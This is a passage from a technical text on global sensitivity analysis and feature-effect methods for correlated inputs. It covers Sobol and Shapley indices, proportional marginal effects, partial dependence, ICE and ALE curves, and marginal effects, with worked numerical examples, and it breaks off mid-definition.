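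To get the first-order index of x1, hold x1 fixed and average over x2. Points with a given x1 have an average x2 of 0.9·x1, so the average output is 1.9·x1, which has a variance of 3.61. To get the total index, hold x2 fixed instead. This leaves x1 with a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Therefore

S_1 = 3.61/3.8 = 0.95 and T_1 = 0.19/3.8 = 0.05

and x2 has the same two values. With independent inputs, the first-order index is a part of the total index and cannot exceed it. Here the "part" is 19 times the "whole", the first-order indices sum to 1.9, and the total indices sum to 0.1. The calculation is correct, but the indices now measure different things. The first-order index credits x1 with everything it reveals about the output, including what it reveals about x2. The total index counts only what x1 adds for someone who already knows x2.

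The functional decomposition behind the indices also fails. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) applies the usual decomposition by conditional averages to a linear function of two correlated inputs. For x1 + x2, it produces the components 1.9·x1 and 1.9·x2 and an "interaction" of −0.9·(x1 + x2), although the function has no interaction. Because these components are correlated, their variances sum to about 10.3, while the variance of the function is 3.8.

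Other ways of splitting the variance of f give shares that sum to the total, but they contradict each other. One can write x2 as 0.9·x1 + e, where e is independent of x1. Then f = 1.9·x1 + e, so x1 gets 95% of the variance and e, the rest of x2, gets 5%. Starting from x2 reverses the two shares, and nothing in the function or the data favours either order. If an analyst ignores the correlation and samples the inputs independently, each input gets half, but the total variance is then 2, which is not the variance of the real output.

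### Shapley effects

Shapley effects average over all the orders. They use a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a team among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the value of a group u of inputs is the share of the variance that they explain together:

c(u) = Var(E[f | x_u]) / Var(f)

The Shapley effect of input i is

Sh_i = (1/d) · Σ [c(u ∪ {i}) − c(u)] / n(u)

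where d is the number of inputs, the sum runs over all groups u that do not contain i, including the empty group, and n(u) is the number of such groups with the same size as u. In other words, add the inputs one at a time in a random order, note how much the explained share rises when i enters, and average this rise over all orders. Two inputs have only two orders:

| Order | Rise due to x1 | Rise due to x2 |
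|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| x2, then x1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average (Shapley effect) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An input's contribution equals its first-order index when it enters first and its total index when it enters last. Adding an input never lowers the explained share of variance, so no effect is negative. The increases in each order sum to 1, so the effects also sum to 1.

For independent inputs, the rule divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the earlier example x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x1·x3, half of the interaction's variance of 9 goes to x1 and half to x3, so the effects are 5.5/14, 4/14 and 4.5/14. Each effect lies between the input's first-order and total indices, or equals both. When inputs are correlated, an effect can fall outside this range. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, study f = x1 + x2·x3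 with x1 and x3 correlated. With unit variances and a correlation of 0.7, x3 has a first-order index of 0.245 and a total index of 0.255, but a Shapley effect of 0.29.

### The unused input

The main objection to Shapley effects is that they can give credit to an input that has no effect on the output. Suppose f = x1, and x2 stays in the table with its correlation of 0.9. Alone, x2 explains 0.81 of the variance, because it predicts x1 well. It therefore receives 0.81 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second. Its Shapley effect is the average of the two, 0.405.

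In *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this result "Shapley's joke" and consider it a defect when the goal is to find irrelevant inputs. An analyst who cannot see the formula could not tell from the Shapley effects that the model ignores x2. Herin and colleagues accept that the same number can be useful for finding important inputs, since effects due to correlation may matter for that purpose.

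Iooss and Prieur analyze the same function and attribute x2's share to a rule that is meant to count dependence. They consider this useful because an effect near zero rules out both a direct influence and one through correlation. Owen and Prieur defend equal shares even for f = 1,000,000·x1 + x2, where x1 is always exactly a million times x2. They argue that either input alone determines the output, although the coefficients and variances both suggest that x1 matters far more.

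In Molnar and colleagues' terms, the figure of 0.405 is true to the data but not to the model. Suppose a bank's model ignores an applicant's ethnicity but uses income, which is correlated with it. A large Shapley effect for ethnicity would show that ethnicity helps to predict the model's decisions, which the bank may need to know, but it would not show that the model uses ethnicity.

In some cases a share of zero would be misleading. Hirono and Goda (2026), in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, study a flood model in which two uncertain parameters determine how large the river flows tend to be. The formula for the water level contains the flows but not the parameters. When the parameters are very uncertain, each receives about 0.9% of the variance, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

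### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues propose an index that gives unused inputs nothing. Their proportional marginal effects (PME) also average over orders but give the orders unequal weights, calculated from the total indices of groups of inputs. For two inputs, the definition reduces to

PME_i = T_i / (T_1 + T_2)

When f = x1, the total indices are 0.19 and 0, so x1 receives all of the variance. When f = x1 + x2, each input receives 0.5, as before. The two methods differ most when correlated inputs have unequal coefficients. For f = x1 + 3·x2 with a correlation of 0.9, the Shapley effects are 0.45 and 0.55, while the PME are 0.10 and 0.90. Herin and colleagues prove that if no input is an exact function of the others, the PME are zero for inputs the model doesn't use and positive for all others.

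They also compared the methods on a simulated robot arm with four segment lengths and four angles, all of which affect the output. The length of the first segment ranked first under both methods, with 35% of the variance by Shapley effects and 48% by PME. The second angle moved from third place to second under PME. They count the clearer ranking as an advantage, but the example has no known correct ranking, and they describe their tests as quite limited.

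The clearer rankings that PME give can also be less stable, because PME are ratios of small numbers when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose both total indices for x1 + x2 are 0.05, but sampling error makes the estimates 0.06 and 0.04. The PME then change from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, while the Shapley effects change only to 0.51 and 0.49.

### Generalised decompositions

Another approach is to calculate the shares from the functional decomposition for dependent inputs described earlier. There, x1 + x2 has the components x1 and x2 and no false interaction. Each input's share is the variance of its component plus its covariance with the other component, divided by the total variance, which gives (1 + 0.9)/3.8 = 0.5.

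These shares can be negative, however, because covariances can be. For f = x1 + 3·x2 with a correlation of −0.9, the variance is 4.6, the share of x1 is (1 − 2.7)/4.6 = −0.37, and the share of x2 is 1.37. Owen and Prieur object that an unused input, with a share of zero, would then rank above an input that the function uses.

Owen and Prieur's second objection concerns the condition under which *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) guarantees a unique decomposition. For any group of inputs, the joint density must everywhere be at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if that group were independent of the rest. Correlated normal inputs violate this condition, and so do tables in which some combinations are impossible, such as a table of sea turtles with one column for "male" and another for "bearing eggs". Shapley effects exist in all these cases.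 The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the simple split of x1 + x2 shows, and later work takes other approaches. For example, *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) builds the components with oblique projections, which do not force the components to be uncorrelated.

Estimating the components is difficult because no closed formulas exist for dependent inputs. *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) handles large numbers of inputs by assuming that only a few components matter. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a more recent algorithm, TreeHFD, which estimates the decomposition from a data sample with ensembles of decision trees.

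### Grouping correlated inputs

Treating correlated inputs as a single input is often the simplest solution. Suppose we add an independent standard normal input x3 to the example, so that f = x1 + x2 + x3. The variance is 4.8, the group of x1 and x2 has a Sobol index of 3.8/4.8 = 0.79, and x3 has an index of 0.21. First-order and total indices agree again, and the shares sum to 1. This works whenever the groups are independent of one another. Any interactions between groups affect the indices in the usual way.

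Iooss and Prieur find grouping unsatisfactory because an analyst may need an index for each input. That matters less if the inputs mean something as a group, as latitude and longitude do when they give a location. Grouping helps little when almost every column is correlated with every other, as in many medical tables, because the only independent group may be the whole table.

### Estimating Shapley effects

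The definition of Shapley effects uses every possible group of inputs. Ten inputs form 1,023 groups, and 30 form more than a billion. The usual remedy is to sample orders of the inputs at random, since each order gives one contribution for every input. Calculating c(u) is a separate difficulty, because it requires realistic values of the remaining inputs given those in u.

An analyst who already has a table of inputs and outputs can use similar rows in place of new draws, without running the model again. For each row, the method finds the rows with the closest values of the inputs in u and measures how much their outputs vary. Herin and colleagues used this method, with six neighbours per row, to estimate both of their indices for the robot arm from 2,000 rows. With many inputs, even the nearest rows are far apart, so the approximation gets worse.

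If a simulator is slow, an emulator can replace it here too, provided the emulator is accurate enough. Iooss and Prieur tested this on a standard test function with three inputs, two of them correlated, and estimated the effects from about 82,000 emulator predictions. An emulator trained on 200 runs explained 98% of the variance in the output and gave accurate estimates. One trained on 50 runs explained 78%, and its estimates were much worse.

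Hirono and Goda address models whose inputs are easy to generate in one direction only. In the flood model, drawing the parameters and then the flows is easier than drawing parameters that fit a given flow. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that approaches the required distribution gradually, so stopping it early leaves a bias. They remove this bias with a correction from a second, delayed copy of the walk. They also use the same random numbers for all the groups in an order, which reduced the variance of the estimates by 60 to 78% in two models with nine inputs.

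In a test with eight inputs and known answers, 8,192 samples gave a typical error of 0.48% of the output variance with the correction and 0.58% without it. In the flood model, the uncorrected method was about as accurate or more accurate overall for the same number of model evaluations. However, the uncorrected method gave negative estimates for the two flow parameters, and Shapley effects cannot be negative. Hirono and Goda also found that a simpler estimator was more efficient in the eight-input test, where exact conditional draws were available.

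For larger numbers of inputs, Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, study which inputs explain a rare failure, meaning that the output exceeds a threshold. They start from a sample of failures that an earlier analysis has already produced. If p is the probability of failure, the explained share of a group is

c(u) = p/(1 − p) · (E[g_u/h_u] − 1)

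where h_u is the density of the group's inputs overall, g_u is their density among failures, and the average runs over failures. If the inputs in u are distributed the same way in both cases, the ratio is 1 and they explain nothing. The method needs no new model runs, but the analyst must know the overall distribution of the inputs and estimate their distribution among failures.

The calculation was most accurate overall when a mixture of normal distributions supplied the densities. With 30 correlated inputs, 5,000 failures and 100 random orders, this version took 1 hour 26 minutes on a desktop computer. Using kernel density estimation instead took 56 minutes but gave very wide error intervals. Using normalizing flows, a type of neural network, took 26 hours and estimated the largest effects poorly.

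All three versions did less well on a forest fire model with ten inputs, where they gave similar answers that missed the reference values. The error intervals of Monteiro and colleagues do not include bias from the density estimates, so neither narrow intervals nor agreement between the versions guarantees accuracy.

### What each index can decide

The table shows the index of x2 for the two functions used above, with a correlation of 0.9.

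| Index | f = x1 + x2 | f = x1 | Can decide | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.95 | 0.81 | Which single input to learn exactly | Which pair to learn, or whether the model uses an input |
| Total | 0.05 | 0 | Whether the other inputs can replace this one | Whether several inputs can go at once |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 0.405 | How to report shares that include dependence | Whether the model uses an input |
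| PME | 0.5 | 0 | Which inputs are unused | Whether an unused input predicts the output |

The first-order index is still the average reduction in variance from learning one input, even if that input is only a proxy for another. But the reductions for separate inputs cannot be added together. In the sum, learning x1 removes 95% of the variance, and learning x2 afterwards removes only the remaining 5%. Someone who can measure only two inputs should therefore compare the share of variance that each pair explains.

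When inputs are correlated, a small total index doesn't mean that the analyst can fix the input at any reasonable value without much error. In the sum, replacing x2 with its best prediction from x1, 0.9·x1, leaves an error of 5% of the variance, while fixing x2 at 0 leaves 26%. Dropping both inputs because each has a total index of 0.05 would remove all the variation.

A Shapley effect of exactly zero shows that an input is irrelevant, because the effect is an average that includes both the input's first-order index and its total index. A small positive effect is weaker evidence of irrelevance when there are many inputs. If a table contains ten identical copies of the only input that matters, each copy has a Shapley effect of 0.1, although any one of them completely determines the output.

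## Drawing the average effect of one feature

A sensitivity index is one number per feature. It can show that age matters to a model's predictions, but not whether the predicted risk rises steadily with age, peaks at 50 or jumps at 65. To find out, an analyst varies the feature, records the predictions and plots them as a curve. Analysts can average these predictions over a data set in several ways, and different methods can give very different curves when features are correlated.

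### ICE curves and partial dependence

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is the prediction for one data point as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. Partial dependence (PD) is the average of the ICE curves:

PD(x) = (1/n) · Σ f(x, other features of point i)

Here x is a value of the feature under study, and the sum runs over all n data points. Jerome Friedman introduced PD in 2001, and ICE curves followed in 2015. One procedure gives both:

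1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, for example 50 of them.
2. For each grid value, copy the data table and write that value into every row of the feature's column.
3. Run the model on all the copies. The predictions for one row across the copies form its ICE curve.
4. Average the predictions within each copy to get the PD curve.

A grid of K values takes K·n predictions for n data points. Quantiles of the feature make a safer grid than evenly spaced values, because they lie where the data are.

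In the example function f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x1·x3, x3 has no single-feature effect, so its PD curve is flat. Four data points show what the average hides:

| Point | x1 | x2 | Prediction at x3 = −1 | At x3 = 0 | At x3 = 1 | Change from x3 = 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| C | 0.5 | −1 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
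| Average (PD) | | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each ICE curve is a straight line with slope 3·x1. The four slopes average to zero, so the PD curve is flat. It would also be flat if the model ignored the feature.

The raw ICE curves show the difference, but not clearly, because the lines' heights depend on x1 and x2. Centring removes these differences in height. The analyst picks an anchor value of the feature and subtracts each curve's value at that anchor from the whole curve. With the anchor at x3 = 0, all four lines pass through zero and fan out on both sides, two rising and two falling. If the model ignored a feature, every centred curve for that feature would be a flat line at zero.

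Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, anchor the curves at the feature's mean and colour them by the value of another feature. When the curves are coloured by x1, the colours run in order from the steepest fall to the steepest rise, which identifies x1 as the feature that interacts with x3, whereas colouring by x2 gives a random mixture. An algorithm can also search for subgroups in which the curves have similar shapes.

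### M-plots and accumulated local effects

PD combines each grid value with the other features of every data point. Two other curves use only the points that already have a similar value of the feature. The simpler one is the M-plot, the average prediction among points with a given value:

M(x) = E[f | x_j = x]

In practice, the analyst averages the predictions for points in a narrow band around x. The M stands for "marginal", which is confusing because the M-plot uses the conditional distribution, and some software calls the PD plot a "marginal plot".

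Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative to both. The final version, written with Jingyu Zhu, appeared in 2020. ALE averages slopes instead of predictions and then adds them up:

ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_j | x_j = z] dz − constant

The integral runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x. The estimate needs no derivatives, so it also works for tree-based models:

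1. Divide the range of the feature into bins at its quantiles, so that each bin contains about the same number of points.
2. For each point in a bin, predict once with the feature at the upper edge of the bin and once with it at the lower edge. Take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

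Suppose the model is f = x1·x2, and the bin from x1 = 0.5 to x1 = 1 contains three points, with x2 = 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. Moving them from the lower edge to the upper edge changes their predictions by 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6, so the curve rises by the average of these changes, 0.35, across this bin.

Taking differences keeps the separate effects of other features out of the curve. If the model is x1 + x2², both predictions in a difference contain the same x2² term, which cancels but would remain in an M-plot.

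ALE needs two predictions per data point, however many bins there are, while a PD curve with 50 grid values needs 50. Apley compared the two on US census records of 30,162 people, using a 6,000-tree model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The curves were nearly identical, but the ALE curve with 500 bins took about 9 seconds and the PD curve with 100 grid values took about 9 minutes.

The height of an ALE curve means nothing, because the constant added to it is arbitrary. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, points out that software packages also place PD curves at different heights, so one should compare only the changes along a curve. ALE also needs the feature's values to have an order, so for a feature such as blood group, the analyst has to invent one.

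### Three curves for one function

If the features are independent, PD, the M-plot and ALE all have the same shape. Suppose instead that f = x1·x2, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The curves of x1 are then:

- **PD:** x2 averages 0 over all points, so the average prediction is 0 at every value of x1.
- **M-plot:** among points with a given x1, x2 averages 0.9·x1, so the average prediction is 0.9·x1².
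- **ALE:** the slope in x1 is x2, which averages 0.9·z among points with x1 = z. Adding up these slopes gives 0.45·x1², and centring turns this into 0.45·(x1² − 1).

Apley's 2016 text prints the ALE curve without the factor of one half that the integration produces. Grömping's general formula includes it.

None of these curves is a miscalculation, because each answers a different question:

| Curve | Question | Change from x1 = 0 to x1 = 2 |
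|---|---|---|
| PD | What would the average prediction be if all points had this x1 and kept their own x2? | 0 |
| M-plot | What is the average prediction among points that have this x1? | 3.6 |
| ALE | What do small steps in x1 add up to if each step uses only the points already there? | 1.8 |

Points with x1 = 2 have an average x2 of 1.8, so their predictions average 3.6. If all points had x1 = 2, half of them would have a negative x2, and the positive and negative predictions would cancel. For the real points near x1 = 2, a small increase in x1 raises the prediction by about 1.8 per unit, but PD does not show this.

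The ALE curve adds up small steps taken by different points. Its slope at each value of x1 describes the real points near that value, but the change between two distant values, such as the 1.8 between 0 and 2, does not describe what would happen to any particular group. Points at x1 = 0 have an average x2 of 0, so moving them to x1 = 2 would not change their average prediction. Moving the points at x1 = 2 down to 0 would lower their average prediction by 3.6.

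A more basic problem with M-plots is that, like other conditional methods, they can show an effect for a feature the model never uses. For f = x2, with the same correlation, the M-plot of x1 has slope 0.9, while the PD and ALE plots are flat. Grömping knows of no scientific recommendation for using M-plots as effect curves. They are still the right choice for other purposes, such as reporting what a model predicts for 80-year-olds.

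### Curves drawn from empty regions

With a trained model, extrapolation is another problem for PD. In the example above, half of the predictions averaged at x1 = 2 are for pairs with a negative x2, which almost never occur in the data.

Apley tested how much this matters with 200 points scattered closely around the line x2 = x1. The outcome was exactly x1 + x2², so the correct curve for x1 is a straight line. A regression tree with 100 leaves fitted the data well, but its PD curve for x1 was far too high at low values. There, PD averaged in predictions for points with a low x1 and a high x2. The data contained no such points, and the tree's predictions for them were much too large. The ALE curve was close to the correct line.

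He then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 new data sets. Their cross-validated R², the share of the outcome's variation they explained on held-out data, was between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as the noise allowed. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. High accuracy on held-out data therefore does not guarantee a correct PD curve, because the held-out points come from the same narrow band as the training data.

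Permutation importance has the same weakness, since shuffling the x1 column creates the same unrealistic pairs. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), Hooker, Mentch and Zhou prove that the average importance of a feature in a linear regression is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, whatever the correlations. Shuffling does no harm there because a linear model continues in a straight line beyond the data, which a flexible model need not do.

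Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, report that Hooker and colleagues prefer conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among rows whose other features are similar. This method estimates the same quantity as retraining the model without the feature. But like the total Sobol index, that quantity is small whenever another feature can substitute for the one being scored. In the model x1 + x2, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features, x1 scores 2 under ordinary permutation but only 2·(1 − 0.81) = 0.38 under conditional permutation. Zhu and Apley consider this underestimate as serious a problem as extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues offer three replacements for unrestricted shuffling: a conditional version, artificial copies of the features known as knockoffs, and a restricted design taken from ALE plots.

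ALE avoids most extrapolation because it moves each point only to the edges of its own bin. Wide bins undo this advantage. With a single bin, ALE moves every point from the lowest value to the highest, which gives exactly the difference between the two ends of the PD curve. For f = x1·x2 with a correlation of 0.9, two bins that meet at 0 and extend to −3 and 3 give a rise of 2.15 from the middle to either end, though the correct rise is 4.05. Apley asks only for "sufficiently fine" bins. His 500 bins for the census data contained about 60 people each. Bins with only a few points have noisy averages, so the analyst has to balance extrapolation against noise. Quantile bins are widest in the tails of a feature, where the data are sparse, so an ALE curve is least reliable at its ends.

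### Whether ALE or PD is the better average

Extrapolation is a practical argument against PD, but researchers also dispute which curve would be preferable if the model were accurate everywhere. For f = x1·x2, Apley argues that ALE's parabola may be more informative than PD's flat line, because in the real data raising x1 tends to lower the prediction where x1 is negative and raise it where x1 is positive, as in a quadratic relationship. But he also calls the debate "largely academic", because no one should interpret single-feature effects in isolation when interactions are strong.

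Grömping rejects this defence. Her main example is

f = 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2

where x1 has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and x2 has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. One more unit of x2 changes the prediction by −0.5 + 0.1·x1, which is 0.5 at the average x1. The PD curve of x2 has this slope everywhere, but the slope of the ALE curve depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | PD slope | ALE slope at x2 = 40 | At x2 = 50 | At x2 = 60 |
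|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

With a negative correlation, points with a low x2 tend to have a high x1, which makes the slope steeper there. Grömping compares this with the M-plot, which is generally rejected because its curve includes the effect of a correlated feature. In ALE, the correlated feature affects the slope instead, and she argues that anyone who accepts this would also have to accept M-plots. She concludes that ALE is conceptually flawed whenever correlations and interactions both matter, and that PD is the only convincing choice.

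The comparison is only partly fair, because M-plots are wrong even for models without interactions and give effects to features the model does not use, while ALE has neither problem. PD's constant slope of 0.5 can also describe few of the real points. At x2 = 60 with a correlation of −0.9, these points have an average x1 of 6.4 and an average slope of 0.14. Grömping also credits PD with recovering the shape of any product of single-feature functions, up to a constant factor. For f = x1·x2, however, this factor is the mean of x2, which is zero, so the PD curve is flat.

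Grömping accepts that PD extrapolates. She trained two random forests on 2,000 simulated points from her example, with a correlation of −0.9. Both explained 95.3% of the variation in the outcome, while a linear model of the correct form explained 96.2%. On a grid that included the empty corners, the forests had mean squared errors of 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for the linear model. For the worse forest, ALE did better than PD by her own test. The PD curve was almost flat, while the ALE curve rose at roughly the right rate in the middle of the range but fell slightly at the ends.

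The dispute matters less if the analyst uses more than one curve. Grömping recommends plotting PD together with ICE curves and marking the actual data point on each ICE curve, to show which parts of the curves are supported by data. When the plotted feature is strongly correlated with another, she draws separate PD curves for different ranges of the other feature, each covering only the values of the plotted feature that occur in that range. In data on 392 cars, engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. Separate curves for five horsepower groups showed that predicted fuel economy falls steeply with displacement for the weakest engines and hardly changes for the strongest.

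Drawing both PD and ALE also helps. If they agree, as they did for the census data, it doesn't matter which one is used. If they disagree, the cause is extrapolation, an interaction between correlated features, or both.

Plots for pairs of features need similar care, because ALE assigns part of an interaction to the single-feature curves and leaves only the remainder for the pair. For f = x1·x2, the remainder is x1·x2 − 0.45·(x1² + x2²), which is only 0.4 at x1 = x2 = 2, although the prediction is 4. In the census model, Apley added the curve for weekly working hours to the remainder and found that the total for 75-year-olds rose by about 0.6 on the log-odds scale as hours rose from 35 to 80. The remainder alone fell by 0.5, which could be misread as longer hours lowering their predicted chance of a high income.

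### Importance scores from curves

A curve that varies a lot suggests an important feature, so the standard deviation of the PD curve can serve as an importance score. For independent features, its square is the numerator of the first-order Sobol index. Like that index, the score misses effects that occur only through interactions, so it gives x3 in the example function a value of 0. The variance of the ALE curve is also 0 for x3, because that curve is flat too. Two proposals from December 2025 solve this by measuring the variation before averaging cancels it out.

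Palar and colleagues take the standard deviation of each ICE curve and average these. The ICE curves of x3 are lines with slope 3·x1, so their standard deviations are 3·|x1|, which average 2.39. Zhu and Apley start from the small differences that ALE computes in each bin. They build a collection of curves by linking one difference from each bin into a path, instead of averaging the differences. Their total score is the variance of this collection, which for x3 is 9, with a square root of 3.

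| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the PD curve | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average standard deviation of the ICE curves | 2.53 | 2.00 | 2.39 |
| Square root of the total ALE score | 3.16 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Both new scores are closely related to existing measures in sensitivity analysis. The ICE scores in this example equal the mean absolute elementary effects of the Morris method, because every ICE curve is a straight line and every feature has a standard deviation of 1. The total ALE scores are 10, 4 and 9, which are also the numerators of the total Sobol indices. Averaging the variances of the ICE curves instead of their standard deviations would give the same three numbers.

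Palar and colleagues tested their score on a function in which x2 has a slope of −5 or 5, depending on the sign of x3, and x1 has a slope of only 0.2. The PD-based scores were 0.116 for x1, 0.003 for x2 and 0.010 for x3, so the least important input ranked first. The ICE-based scores were 0.116, 2.908 and 2.505. Both methods gave the same score for x1, which has no interactions. An input's ICE score cannot be smaller than its PD score, and a gap between the two is a sign of interactions.

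They also report how much the standard deviation varies from one ICE curve to another, as a second sign of interactions. This measure can miss interactions. In the same test, it was zero for x2 because lines with slopes of −5 and 5 have the same standard deviation. For a more realistic model, which predicts the loads on a wind turbine from five inputs, the PD and ICE scores gave the same ranking, with wind speed first, followed by wind direction and wave height. The ICE score also showed that the effects of wind direction and wave height varied most with the other inputs. The method needs as many predictions as PD and assumes independent inputs, because ICE curves extrapolate just as PD does.

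Zhu and Apley designed their scores for correlated features. They prove that a feature's total score is never below the variance of its ALE curve and equals it only if the feature has no interactions. Unlike Shapley effects, the scores need not add up to the output variance. If f = x1 + x2, where each feature has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9, the output variance is 0.2. Scores that sum to 0.2 would make both features look unimportant, although raising either one by one unit adds 1 to the prediction.

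The simplest way to link the differences into paths is to sort the differences in each bin by size, then join the smallest with the smallest and the largest with the largest. With jagged models such as random forests, this puts random errors of the same sign on the same path, which inflates the score. The connected version instead joins points whose other features are similar, giving priority to the features that seem to interact with the one being studied.

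One test repeated the setting with 200 points near a line and 100 newly trained neural networks. The two features had true scores of 0.29 and 0.30. The connected ALE scores averaged 0.289 and 0.308, with standard deviations of 0.034 and 0.031 across networks. Scores based on Shapley values of individual predictions had similar averages but varied two to four times as much. For one network, the Shapley-based scores were 0.689 and 0.005, so an analyst with only that network would have dismissed a feature that mattered about as much as the other.

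A larger test used 10,000 points and four features. The terms for x1, x2 and x3 had equal variance, x1 and x2 also interacted, x2 and x3 had a correlation of 0.9, and x4 had no effect. For a random forest, the square roots of the scores were as follows, with the permutation scores divided by √2 to make them comparable:

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0 |
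| ALE, connected | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| ALE, sorted by size | 2.17 | 2.14 | 1.77 | 0.21 |
| Permutation | 1.62 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 0.11 |

Permutation importance wrongly ranked x3 above x2 for the forest. It ranked them correctly for a neural network with about the same cross-validated accuracy, so the error came from how the forest extrapolates.

Comparing the two ALE scores of a feature can also reveal interactions in real data. Zhu and Apley trained a neural network to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from ten features. The working-day feature ranked fifth by the variation of its ALE curve (0.09) but second by the total score (0.56), because it interacted with the hour of the day. Rentals had strong morning and evening peaks on working days, which disappeared on other days. The connected score took about 3 seconds per feature, compared with 10 seconds to a minute for 50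 rounds of permutation and at least 12 minutes for Shapley values.

These tests do not resolve Grömping's objection, because the interacting features were independent in the simulation and nearly independent in the bicycle data, where almost every day has the same 24 hours. For f = x1·x2 with independent features, the ALE curve of x1 has a variance of 0 and the total score is 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the same model has a curve variance of 0.405 and a total score of 0.595. The ALE scores therefore still depend on the correlation when two correlated features interact, and they can make the interaction look weaker than it is.

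## Measuring the effect of a stated change

A curve covers the whole range of a feature, but many questions are about one particular change. A doctor may ask how a patient's predicted risk would change if the patient lost 5 kg. The forward marginal effect (FME) answers this with the prediction after the change minus the prediction before it:

FME = f(x + h, other features) − f(x, other features)

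The step h is the stated change, here −5 kg, and the other features keep their values. Dividing an FME by its step gives an elementary effect, the basic quantity in the Morris method.

Economists more often use the derivative marginal effect, the slope ∂f/∂x of the prediction function at the data point. People usually read it as the change in the prediction for one more unit of the feature. This reading is correct for a linear model without interactions, because the slope, the FME for a step of 1 and the coefficient are the same number. For most other models, this reading is an approximation.

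### Average effects and effects for an average patient

Suppose a logistic regression predicts a disease from age alone, and the log-odds of the disease are (age − 60)/5. Five more years add 1 to the log-odds of every patient, but the change in risk depends on the starting age:

| Age | Risk now | Risk at five years older | FME (percentage points) | Slope times 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
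| 60 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| 80 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Average | | | 9.1 | 9.5 |

Applied statisticians use three summaries of such effects. The average marginal effect (AME) is the mean over all data points, here 9.1 points. The marginal effect at the means (MEM) is the effect for an artificial data point with every feature at its mean. The mean age is 60, so the MEM is 23.1 points. The marginal effect at representative values (MER) is the effect at values that the analyst chooses, such as 2.9 points for a 40-year-old. Analysts can compute all three from slopes instead of forward differences.

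For the same model and patients, the MEM is two and a half times the AME. A hospital that wants to know how much its patients' average risk would rise needs the AME. The MEM is the effect for an average patient, who may not resemble any real patient, especially when the table has many features.

In *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) used data simulated from a known formula to check how well the average marginal effect (AME) recovers true effects. They trained a support vector machine, a flexible type of model, on 1,000 points with ten features. The formula contained the terms 10·x4 and 5·x5, so increasing x4 by 0.1 should raise the outcome by 1, and increasing x5 by 0.1 should raise it by 0.5. The AMEs were 0.92 and 0.46, and about zero for a feature not in the formula. The 8% shortfall comes from the model's imperfect fit,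 because a forward marginal effect (FME) exactly equals the change in the model's prediction.

Like a flat partial dependence curve, an AME near zero can hide large effects. In the same paper, a model predicts the quality of 4,898 Portuguese white wines on a scale from 1 to 10. The AME of alcohol content is only about 0.06, because large effects on the predicted ratings of individual wines cancel out. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore prefer averages within subgroups, which they call conditional average marginal effects.

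### Where the slope misleads

For f = x², the slope at x is 2x, and three steps show how far it can be from the actual change:

| Start | Step | Slope | Slope times step | Actual change (FME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |

The slope is accurate for the small step and a third too low for the step of 1. For the step from −1 to 1, it implies a large fall, but the prediction ends up unchanged. The FME is exact in all three cases. In the last row, however, the prediction falls from 1 to 0 by the middle of the step and then rises back to 1, so the FME of 0 could mislead a reader into thinking that x has no effect.

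### The non-linearity measure

Scholbeck and colleagues add a score for how well a straight line describes the prediction along the step. Let t run from 0 at the start of the step to 1 at its end, let f(t) be the prediction on the way, and let g(t) be the straight line between the first and last predictions. The non-linearity measure is

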